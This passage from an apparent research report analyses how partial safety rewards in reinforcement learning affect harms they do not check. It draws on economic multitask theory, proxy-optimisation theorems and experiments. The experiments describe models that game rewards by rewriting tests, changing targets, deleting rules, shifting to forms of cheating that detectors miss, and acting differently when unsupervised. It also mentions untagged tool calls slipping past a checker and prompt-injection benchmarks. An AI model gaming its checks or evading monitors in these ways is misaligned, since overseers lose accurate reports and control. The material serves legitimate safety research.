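The formula also simplifies by treating outcomes as unrelated. In a neural network, an update that discourages outside email can also make the agent post public links more or less often. Barzdukas and colleagues built an extreme example by fine-tuning a small model to answer as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. This training selected Alice, including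 her refusals, so accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63% while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

If an agent's avoidance of outside email is similarly tied to a general care for confidentiality, penalising outside email could strengthen both and produce generalised avoidance. If the avoidance is tied to a habit of sharing by link, the same penalty could make links more common than rescaling would. Barzdukas and colleagues created their bundles deliberately, so the experiment shows that such ties can determine the result, but it doesn't show which ties ordinary models have.

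Nor can training reward a route that the agent never tries. The formula multiplies any starting probability above zero, however small, but real training learns only from the attempts it samples. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation:

| Model | Before training | After training |
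|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

If the office agent takes a route once in a thousand attempts, that route will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts. A short training run is therefore unlikely to make a rare evasion habitual, but it will often reinforce a common one like the public link.

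On one hard mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues' model started with a success rate of 3.92%. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to 10.2%, and rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A task reward that gives partial credit for milestones might likewise lead an agent, step by step, to a harmful route it rarely took at first.

Since the formula can be wrong in either direction, developers need to follow unchecked harm while training is under way. Soubki and colleagues give an exact account of how any such trait changes from one update to the next, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For a trait that an observer can read off the attempt itself, it reduces to

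change in the trait's average = Cov(ω, *s*)

When the equation is applied to public links, *s* is 1 if an attempt contains one and 0 otherwise. ω is the attempt's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Links become more common when the update favours attempts that contain them over the average attempt. The equation holds regardless of how the network connects one behaviour with another. In the hint experiment, estimates summed over the whole run came within 0.033 of the measured change in the model's tendency to follow wrong hints. The equation cannot forecast a run, because it requires the model from both before and after each update. But with an oracle to score a sample of attempts, developers could see an unchecked harm growing before training ends.

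### A reward that looked for tagged tool calls

A published case comes close to a route change. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of two sizes, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in a sandbox that simulates tools. The agents marked each tool call with a tag, which made calls easy for code to find. An attempt earned nothing if its reasoning tags did not pair up or if it failed to end properly. Otherwise the reward depended on the situation:

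| Situation | What earned the reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request | At least one valid tagged tool call, with no request for confirmation |
| Malicious request | No tagged tool call, and a final answer that a classifier accepts as a refusal |
| Sensitive request | A request for confirmation, then a tool call only if the simulated user says yes |
| Malicious output from a tool | A warning in the form of a request for confirmation, then the same rule |

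Sha and colleagues found that the tag check alone was not enough for malicious requests, because a model trained with it could still try to call tools without writing the tag. They therefore added the refusal classifier, which is a judge in this report's terms. A response that refuses in words but also writes out an untagged call might still pass both checks.

This fits route change best of the four outcomes, because the agent attempts the forbidden act in a form the checker does not recognise. But the evidence is thin. Sha and colleagues do not report how often the model made untagged calls, and they have no run without the safety reward, so the model may have made such calls just as often without the tag check, in which case the outcome would be persistence. The calls may also have done nothing, since the sandbox has to decode a tool call before running it.

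The results for the finished method compare trained agents with untrained ones. ASB is a public benchmark of risky requests, InjecAgent tests whether instructions hidden in tool outputs can hijack the agent, and BFCL measures ordinary skill at calling tools. Lower scores are better on InjecAgent, and higher scores are better on ASB and BFCL.

| Model | Safety training | Own malicious requests | ASB | InjecAgent | BFCL |
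|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0.9 | 15.3 | 36.8 | 95.3 |
| 7B | User requests | 99.2 | 69.9 | 26.7 | 84.3 |
| 7B | User requests and tool outputs | 99.9 | 50.1 | 28.3 | 91.3 |
| 14B | None | 5.6 | 31.9 | 12.4 | 95.5 |
| 14B | User requests | 97.3 | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68.5 |
| 14B | User requests and tool outputs | 99.2 | 43.5 | 3.0 | 67.3 |

The near-perfect scores come from the researchers' own test, which covers the kind of request they trained on. Evidence for displacement is mixed. The 14B model trained only on user requests, whose safety reward did not cover attacks through tool outputs, got much worse on InjecAgent, from 12.4 to 51.4. But the 7B model improved after the same training, and the 14B model improved on a harder version of InjecAgent, from 43.6 to 34.2. Rewarding tool calls on ordinary requests may also have made the larger model more likely to follow any instruction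 that involves a tool. A control run with only the ordinary-request reward would have tested this.

Extending the reward to tool outputs lowered the 14B model's InjecAgent score to 3.0, but its ASB score also fell, from 88.8 to 43.5. Its BFCL score had already dropped by 27 points after training on user requests alone, so part of the apparent gain in safety may come from the agent becoming worse at using tools. An untrained 14B model with a prompt-based guard is an extreme example of this. It scored 91.5 on ASB, higher than either trained version, but its score on Sha and colleagues' own set of ordinary tasks fell from 75.0 to 4.3.

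## The argument that an incomplete reward worsens what it omits

After safety training, Sha and colleagues' agents did worse on some attacks that their reward ignored and better on others. A long-standing argument from economics predicts that omitted things should get worse. It has four premises:

1. Several things matter in the agent's work, such as finishing the task, keeping the report confidential and leaving old files intact.
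2. The reward depends on only some of them.
3. Training moves the agent towards whatever earns reward.
4. The things that matter compete for something limited, such as time or attention, so more of one leaves less for the others.

If all four premises hold, the agent takes resources away from what the reward omits, which for harms means displacement. The fourth premise fits harms least well, but it is the one that distinguishes this argument from the rescaling described above, in which unchecked harms grow only because probabilities must add up to 1.

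### Workers with several tasks

The argument uses a model that Holmstrom and Milgrom developed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure output and reward it. One of their examples is teachers' pay. Critics of bonuses based on test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may produce more by neglecting quality or abusing shared machines.

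In the simplest version, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, at a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer can measure only the first task and pays α per unit of it. The worker adds effort until another unit costs as much as it earns. It follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations that a higher α changes effort on the unmeasured task at the rate

∂*t*₂/∂α = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

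The subscripts on *C* denote second derivatives, so *C*₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of *C*₁₂ determines how rewarding the measured task changes effort on the unmeasured one. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and effort on the unmeasured task falls. If it is negative, they are complements and that effort rises. If it is zero, that effort doesn't change.

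Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study tasks that are perfect substitutes for the worker, who minds only the total effort and not how it is divided. A homeowner, for instance, can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is courteous or pays attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the builder to put no effort into courtesy or detail. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed wage. A fixed wage works because the workers in their model are content to do a certain amount without extra pay and will divide it as the employer prefers.

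A trained agent has no equivalent of the fixed wage. If the office agent's developers remove the check on outside email, the task reward still pushes the agent towards anything that gets the report delivered. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken incentives when much of what matters is hard to measure would therefore apply to the task reward as well. They also point out that employers can restrict competing activities instead of paying for the unmeasured one. For the office agent, that could mean disabling public links.

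### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into a theorem about AI systems. The state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, each of which people want more of. A robot changes the state to increase a proxy that depends on only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. The theorem needs three conditions:

- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute it includes always scores higher.
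- All the attributes share a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises with every attribute, including the omitted ones.
- The robot's changes converge to a state that maximises the proxy.

Every omitted attribute then ends at its lowest possible value.

Suppose the robot has settled on a state that maximises the proxy, and that an omitted attribute, such as confidentiality, is above its minimum in that state. Lowering confidentiality slightly frees some room under the constraint, which the robot can use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, such as speed. This raises the proxy, because the proxy depends on speed and not on confidentiality. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy, which contradicts the assumption.

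Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

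The theorem does not imply that people end up worse off than they began. A further theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The philosopher Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions exclude any measure of value with a worst possible level, even though proxies can fail under such measures too. Neth also objects that the conditions can hold when the proxy does some good.

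In Neth's example, value is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither attribute can go below zero. Maximising *x* alone leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2. The simpler condition Neth proposes is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state that minimises it is worse than the present one. For the office agent, the condition holds if making every report public would be worse than today's situation, however quickly the reports arrived, and many employers would agree that it would be.

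### Effort on checked and unchecked harms

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow the agent to care somewhat about things that its reward omits. The agent divides a budget of effort *B* among *N* dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers *K*. Effort *e*ᵢ on dimension *i* produces quality *g*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer gives each dimension a weight *w*ᵢ, while the agent behaves as if the weights were

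λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a checked dimension

(1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for an unchecked one

Here *r*ᵢ is the weight of dimension *i* in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts no more effort into any unchecked dimension than the designer would ideally want, and claim that it puts in less whenever every dimension receives some effort.

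Comparing an agent with an ideal allocation cannot show that a safety reward made anything worse, because an agent trained on the task alone also falls short of the ideal. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes such accounts as explaining why omitted dimensions can remain under-optimised without a malicious agent. That is closer to a claim that existing neglect continues than to a claim that the reward worsens it.

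The missing comparison can still be made with the model. Suppose three dimensions matter equally: finishing the task, avoiding a checked harm and avoiding an unchecked harm. Each has a true weight of 1, effort *e* produces √*e*, the budget is 3 and λ is 0.5. Rewarded dimensions have *r* = 1, so the agent's weights are 1 for rewarded dimensions and 0.5 for the others. The agent's best effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of that dimension's weight. When the reward includes the task and the check, the ratio is 1 : 1 : 0.25, which gives efforts of 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3.

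| Effort on | Task | Checked harm | Unchecked harm | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Control: reward for the task only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.83 |
| Reward for the task and the check | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.89 |

Compared with the ideal, effort on the unchecked harm falls by two thirds, but total value falls by only about 4%, because effort has diminishing returns and the other two dimensions gain. Compared with the control, the safety reward causes displacement, reducing effort on the unchecked harm from 0.5 to 0.33, but it raises total value by about 2%. An incomplete safety reward can therefore worsen what it omits and still be worth having. This conclusion depends heavily on the weights. If the unchecked harm were a leak of the whole customer database, few designers would give it the same weight as finishing the task.

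Displacement also depends on λ staying the same. If training on the check teaches the agent to care more about the designer's aims in general, λ falls. In this example, effort on the unchecked harm exceeds the control's 0.5 once λ drops below about 0.37. The model can represent generalised avoidance as this fall in λ, but it doesn't predict whether the fall will occur.

Wang and Huang's written proof supports the strict inequality only when every dimension turns effort into quality in the same way, but the following argument proves it more generally. Suppose the agent put the ideal effort into some unchecked dimension. At an optimum, one more unit of effort adds the same weighted value in every dimension. The agent's weight on the unchecked dimension is (1 − λ) times the true one, so this common value must be (1 − λ) times the common value in the ideal allocation. Every other unchecked dimension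 would therefore receive its ideal effort too. Checked dimensions have more than (1 − λ) times their true weight, so each would receive more than its ideal effort. The total would exceed the budget, which is impossible.

The argument can fail when some dimensions receive no effort, although Wang and Huang write that such cases strengthen their conclusions. Suppose there are two dimensions, effort *e* produces ln(1 + *e*) in each, and the budget is 3 units. The checked dimension has a true weight of 10 and the unchecked one has a weight of 1. The ideal allocation puts all 3 units into the checked dimension, because effort there still adds value at a rate of 10/4 = 2.5 when the budget runs out, while effort on the other dimension would add value at a rate of at most 1. An agent rewarded only for the checked dimension chooses the same allocation, so no value is lost. Their claims that the agent's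 allocation always differs from the ideal and always has lower value therefore need the condition that every dimension receives some effort.

### Whether more tools leave more unchecked

Wang and Huang's boldest claim concerns agents with many tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly, and that a fraction α of the pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. With *T* tools the number of dimensions is then at least

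*N*(*T*) = *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2

If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions they can check tends to zero. Wang and Huang call this share "coverage", but it differs from the coverage defined earlier, which weights each harm by how often the agent causes it. A pair of tools that the agent never combines lowers their figure even though it causes no harm.

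Suppose α is 0.1 and developers write one check per tool. Ten tools give at least 14.5 dimensions, so the checks cover at most 10/14.5, or 69%. A hundred tools give at least 595 dimensions, so the checks cover at most 17%. Wang and Huang infer from their first proposition that distortion must get worse as this share falls, but the proposition doesn't show that. The last two columns below apply the weights from the earlier example to the smallest possible number of dimensions.

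| Tools | Share of dimensions checked | Effort on each unchecked dimension, relative to the ideal | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 33% | 4% |
| 100 | 17% | 66% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 94% | 1% |

As the number of tools grows, the effort spent on each unchecked dimension gets closer to the ideal, because fewer checked dimensions draw on the budget. The total loss first rises and then shrinks. So even if the share of dimensions checked tends to zero, hacking need not grow "without bound", the phrase in Wang and Huang's abstract. In this example, an agent with a thousand tools mostly follows the aims it had already absorbed.

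The quadratic growth is an assumption. Wang and Huang base it on a comparison with software projects, in which channels of communication multiply with the number of modules. But developers do not need a separate check for every pair of tools if they check the outcome. A test of who can open the quarterly report works whichever tools the agent uses, and so do Sun and colleagues' fingerprints of system files. Outcome checks weaken the link between the number of tools and the number of checks needed, though new tools can also bring new outcomes that need checking.

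Wang and Huang consider a judge that scores the whole trajectory at once, but argue that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge. Yet a sum of separate checks is also a single score, and in their model the agent's behavior depends on which dimensions raise the reward. If a judge's score rose with every dimension in proportion to that dimension's true weight, the agent's weights would be proportional to the designer's and its allocation would be ideal. Real judges fall short because they overlook or misread harms, as the judges in Setia and colleagues' tests did.

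A direct test would give the same model different numbers of tools and measure the effect on the dimensions the reward doesn't check, as Wang and Huang suggest. The nearest evidence compares agents that have tools with models that have none. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and all of them were less likely to refuse harmful requests when they could use tools. The failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, or 17.7% in relative terms. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that models that complied with the rules in text alone had safety failures when they could use tools. These results are a reason to worry about giving models tools at all, but they don't show that adding more tools to an agent that already has many makes matters worse.

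The software package described in *reward-lens* (2026) offers a "distortion index" based on Wang and Huang's paper, but with a different formula. It multiplies the index by log₂(2ᵀ/(*T* + 1) + 1) to account for the number of tools, *T*, and caps the result at 1. With ten tools the multiplier is already about 6.6, so any initial score above roughly 0.15 is capped. The multiplier is a rule of thumb, and high scores on the index are not evidence for the theory.

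### Where harms don't fit the premises

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always increases the reward, but a checker returns only pass or fail. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when all of them pass. At that point, sacrificing an omitted attribute cannot increase the reward.

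In the three-dimension example, suppose the task and the safety check each give a fixed bonus once output reaches 1. The ideal allocation, with one unit of effort on each dimension, earns both bonuses and is also what the agent would choose if it followed only the designer's aims. The agent therefore chooses it, and preventing the unchecked harm gets its full share of effort. If the checks require more than the ideal output, the agent again puts too little effort into preventing the unchecked harm. With a pass mark of 1.1, for example, it puts 1.21 units into each rewarded dimension and leaves only 0.58 for the unchecked one.

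But many agents' task rewards have no such ceiling because they increase with speed or the amount of work done. The proof requires only one attribute whose reward can always increase. In the example, if the task reward keeps rising but the safety check gives a fixed bonus at 1, effort on the unchecked harm falls from 0.5 in the control run to 0.4. It falls to 0.33 when both rewards keep rising. A pass/fail check also puts pressure on the agent until it passes nearly every time.

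A teacher needs time to encourage curiosity, but an agent needs no time to refrain from posting a public link. Declining to email an outsider also does not make it harder for the agent to refrain from posting the link. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, *C*₁₂, which measures how much effort on one task makes additional effort on the other harder, is then zero, and a reward for avoiding one harm has no effect on whether the agent avoids the other.

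Harmful actions can save effort on a task, as wiping the whole cache would do in Hu and colleagues' coding task. When working safely takes more steps, a limit on steps or a reward for speed creates the competition that the argument depends on. But this competition is between safety and the task. Two harms compete with each other only if both are shortcuts to the same goal.

For the office agent, the old mailing list and the public link are both shortcuts to delivering the report, so penalising the outside email may make public links more common. The penalty gives the agent no new reason to overwrite last quarter's report, because overwriting doesn't help with delivery. If the competition argument is right, then, unchecked harms should become more common when they can serve the same purpose as the checked one. This applies especially to route changes, since another route to a harm will often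 achieve the same thing for the task.

The theorem describes where optimisation ends, but real training may stop long before that. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as the proxy is optimised. It derives a safe stopping point, given a limit on how far the proxy can point away from the true reward. Stopping there can miss further safe improvements, and developers who don't know what they have omitted will struggle to set the limit.

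Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small improvements in a proxy help at first, provided that the proxy includes the attributes people currently care about most and that the robot uses whatever resources it frees when it destroys something. Neth suggests stopping whenever overall value starts to fall, but someone has to notice the fall. Even that may not be enough to prevent an unchecked harm, because overall value can rise while the harm grows, as it did in the three-dimension example.

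The danger also depends on how capable the agent is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and an agent of limited capability can do better than either. The capable agent in their proof knows its environment and finds the best available policy, which training on sampled attempts does not guarantee.

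The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong optimisation stays useful when extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors, but can become harmful when the errors are more common. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a "benign" case in which the proxy gradually stops tracking the goal, yet the goal still reaches its maximum. By this reasoning, a safety reward that gives its highest scores to a few very harmful attempts would be dangerous, while one that only fails to distinguish safe attempts from slightly careless ones might not be.

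Before sharing a file, the office agent could look up who is allowed to see it. This habit would prevent both outside emails and public links, so avoiding one complements avoiding the other. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a checked dimension may benefit a related unchecked one, but say that this "attenuates but does not eliminate" the distortion. They are measuring the shortfall from the ideal, and an incomplete reward can leave such a shortfall while still reducing the omitted harm relative to a control run.

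Suppose that in the three-dimension example, half of the effort spent on avoiding the checked harm also counts towards avoiding the unchecked one. Adding the check then raises the effective effort on the unchecked harm from 0.63 to 0.97. The check reduces the unchecked harm if more than about a quarter of the effort carries over, and worsens it if less does. Researchers cannot derive this fraction for a real model from the theory, so they have to estimate it from experiments on which behaviours models learn together.

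### When a small omission is disastrous

A small omission can do more damage than a large one. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine how closely an agent's objective must match human values to rule out the worst outcome. They call an objective catastrophic if every way of optimising it, taken to the limit, drives true value to its minimum.

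If there are finitely many possible states and none is perfect, an objective that misvalues just one of them can lead a strong optimiser to the worst state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. If the objective matches those values except that it gives the crash 1.0, a strong optimiser will choose the crash.

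The result is milder when many states are perfect, because a catastrophic objective must be wrong about all of them and also overrate the worst state. If 30 of 100 states are perfect and the rest vary in value, an objective has to be wrong about at least 31 to be catastrophic. Many office tasks are similar. For example, there are many equally good ways to send a report. The single check on outside email gives full reward to all of them, and also to the public link. By Cross and colleagues' definition, the reward isn't catastrophic, because an agent can maximise it while behaving safely. It doesn't deter an agent from using public links, but it doesn't reward them more than safe methods either.

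If the reward also favors speed, and posting a link is faster than any safe delivery, every top-scoring attempt is harmful. More training then pushes the agent away from safe deliveries. Developers can look for this problem before training by asking whether any attempt that causes an unchecked harm would score higher than the best safe attempt.

Cross and colleagues also prove that, when states vary continuously, a catastrophic objective always exists no matter how close to the true objective it is required to be. They construct one by adding a very narrow spike of reward at the worst possible state. They call this construction not particularly natural, and their theorem gives no probability that training would produce anything like it. The agent would also have to reach the spike by chance during training.

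A complete list of harms does not guarantee safety either. Cross and colleagues consider an agent that runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts enough weight on the number of meals, the agent will sacrifice satisfaction entirely. This kind of outcome is possible whenever some state is bad for people even though no attribute in it can improve without another getting worse. A safety reward can fail in the same way if the penalty for a harm is smaller than the reward the agent gets by causing it, even if a checker catches every case.

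## Experiments that penalise some violations and measure the rest

To learn what a real safety reward does to unchecked harms, researchers have to score each attempt twice, once with the reward that trains the agent and once with a fuller measure that isn't used in training. Few experiments do this, and most of those study cheating on a task, such as a programming test, or the errors of a judge, rather than harm checks written in code. The results are still relevant to the office agent's public links, because some bad attempts lose reward while others keep it, and researchers can count both.

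### Small grid worlds with a hidden score

AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) set the pattern for these experiments with nine small games played on a grid. In some of them, the agent trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, so the supervisor is in effect an incomplete check. In Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for each arrow it crosses in the right direction on a circular track, and the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

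*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the games into text and used four of them to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves but gave no goal or rules. Training used GRPO with groups of four attempts and rewarded only the observed score. The table gives approximate scores for the two larger models.

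| Game and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 | 25 | −56 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | 40 | −63 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |

The first row describes two of three runs because the third stalled. The 14B runs stopped before their scores settled. The smaller models also ended with hidden scores well below their observed scores.

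Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't correct the hidden failures. A gap opened between the two scores, but the hidden scores in the table also rose considerably. These hidden scores combine safety with success at the task, so a model that reaches the goal by crossing the forbidden tile scores higher than one that never reaches it. Çağatan and Zhao also didn't train a control without the supervisor's penalty. Of the four outcomes, persistence fits best because the model keeps taking the shortcut when unwatched, but these scores cannot establish it.

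Their explanation is that the model settles on a rewarded strategy before it tries the safe one. A language model reads the grid well enough to head straight for the nearest reward. Attempts that use this shortcut outscore the more erratic attempts in their group, so GRPO makes the shortcut more common. Soon no attempt takes the safe path, and training then cannot reinforce it. Several remedies failed. Neither giving credit step by step nor showing the model its last ten moves instead of two had any effect. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the model incoherent.

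This explanation isn't needed for the two games in the table. In Absent Supervisor, the unwatched shortcut earns more reward than the safe path, so an agent that had tried both would still take the shortcut. In Boat Race, the trained models stepped back and forth across one arrow for an observed reward of about 22. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed proper laps without training on the game and scored 24. The two scores are so close that training would hardly have favoured laps even if the smaller models had tried them.

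Island Navigation supports the explanation better. In this game the observed reward is also the safety measure, so it checks every harm, yet the models with up to 7 billion parameters still failed. They learned to enter the water as if it were the goal, because entering either one ends the game and falling in early lost fewer points than wandering. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model found the real goal and scored about 45, but the other runs at that size did not match it. A safety reward that covers every harm can therefore still fail if the agent never happens to try the safe method.

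A good hidden score can also be misleading. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a game about accepting interruption because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect.

### Detectors that miss some cheating

The supervisor in the grid world is either present or absent. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied penalties from detectors that err in less obvious ways. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. A loophole let the model write its own version of the function that runs the tests. Wong and colleagues ran the original tests to tell real solutions from cheats, and they repeated every condition ten times. Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs.

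They then penalised the attempts that a detector flagged. One detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a language-model judge. For comparison, they built artificial detectors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels.

Most runs trained against the probe or the judge still cheated. The artificial detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. This is because the artificial detectors erred at random, missing every form of cheating equally often, so the model gained nothing by switching forms. Real detectors regularly miss particular forms, and a model that cheats in those ways keeps its reward. During training, the models shifted to forms of cheating that the detectors recognised less often. Most of the judge's loss of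 accuracy also appeared in three other judges that were not used in training, so keeping a judge out of the reward is not enough to make it an independent measure.

The payoffs show how much random error a penalty can tolerate. If the penalty is 3 points, a cheat that the detector catches keeps 0.5 and one that it misses earns 3.5. With 90% accuracy, cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

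Wong and colleagues put the value of an honest attempt at about 1.25, which is higher than the value of cheating, given that the model solved roughly 35% of problems and that the detector also penalised some honest work. If the detector is only 70% accurate, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and about 0.65 for honesty, so enough random errors can make cheating more rewarding. If the detector is a fixed piece of code, a cheat that it doesn't recognise gets the full 3.5 every time.

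The first version of this experiment, from December 2025, had more encouraging results. With three runs per condition and 200 training steps, a penalty based on a probe held the rate of cheating at about zero, although the probe was right only 80% of the time during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an intermediate version, also found that its best methods prevented any significant increase in cheating. The later study used ten runs of 400 steps, and the model cheated in most runs with an ordinary probe. The reversal has no single explanation because more than one thing changed between the versions, but three short runs were evidently too few to establish whether the penalty works.

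The detectors sometimes worked. In a second environment, the model answered patients who had suggested a diagnosis, and it received half the full reward for agreeing with a wrong one. The first probe did not reduce wrongful agreement. After Wong and colleagues lowered the detection thresholds, added easier questions and changed either the judge or the way they used the probe, the rate fell to that of a model trained without the loophole. In a third environment, the model wrote short biographies and could score higher by padding them with invented facts. An improved judge cut the rate of padding by 86.2 percentage points compared with unpenalised training, while an improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but caught only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned, a drop to be expected when the policy changes.

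In the programming environment, the agent cheated in every control run, so the penalties cannot have made cheating more common. They changed how the agent cheated, so this is a route change.

### The same game with a full check and a partial one

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a simple check can catch every cheat. The model must combine a set of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test. It earns the reward if the returned solution passes the returned test, while a hidden measure records whether the solution solves the original problem. In one attempt, a model had to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Every such cheat changes something other than the blank the model is supposed to fill in, so comparing the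 returned files with the originals reveals it.

The comparison has to include both files. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of attempts, always by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B cheated in 60.7%, always by changing the target and never the test. A check on the test file alone would therefore have covered all of the 7B model's cheating and none of the 3B model's. The difference probably comes from their earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the 7B model was trained on 15,599 worked examples by another model, about 1.2% of which cheated. The 3B model was not trained on any of them.

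Khalifa and colleagues then penalised every cheat by the 7B model, which left no unchecked cheats for training to push it towards. They deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from a reward of 1. Cheating fell below 20%, faster with the larger penalties, and the share of problems the model really solved kept rising. Cheating still earned a higher reward than failing, which may explain why some of it remained. The penalties also reduced cheating on two sets of programming tasks outside the training data.

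Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same game with a check that covers only some of the cheating. They were testing a different training method, but one of their comparisons comes closest to showing what happens when the list of checks is incomplete. After the same kind of preparation, but before reinforcement learning, their model, Qwen3-8B, cheated in 4.7% of attempts. Their check flagged every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, and nothing else.

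| Form of cheating | Flagged by the check? | Before training | After training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the test with one that always passes | Yes | 2.0% | 0% |
| Deleting the rule that each number is used once | No | 1.6% | About 26% |

The size of the penalty made little difference to the result, which is consistent with the standard formula. A developer who looked only at the check would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

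If the harm is passing without solving the problem, this is a clear change of route to the same harm. Ward and colleagues do not report how often the rule was deleted in runs without a penalty, where replacing the test became the usual way to cheat. Their own method partly fills this gap. It lets flagged cheats keep their reward during training, then removes the part of the network that learned them. Unflagged cheats did not emerge while the flagged cheat was still free to spread, which suggests that the penalty caused their rise in the penalised runs.

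The rise is also much larger than rescaling predicts from the averages. Before training, the model solved about 60% of problems on a version with no loophole. A correct solution and a deleted rule earn the same reward, so the formula keeps their ratio at roughly 60 to 1.6, which would leave the deleted rule at under 3% of attempts. But the formula applies to each problem separately. On a problem the model cannot solve, almost nothing except the unflagged cheat earns a reward, so the cheat can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare. With about 40% of problems unsolved at the start, a rate of 26% is unsurprising. Ward and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Wong and colleagues' results fit it. Only 60% of their unpenalised runs learned to cheat when they replaced some of the LeetCode problems with easier ones.

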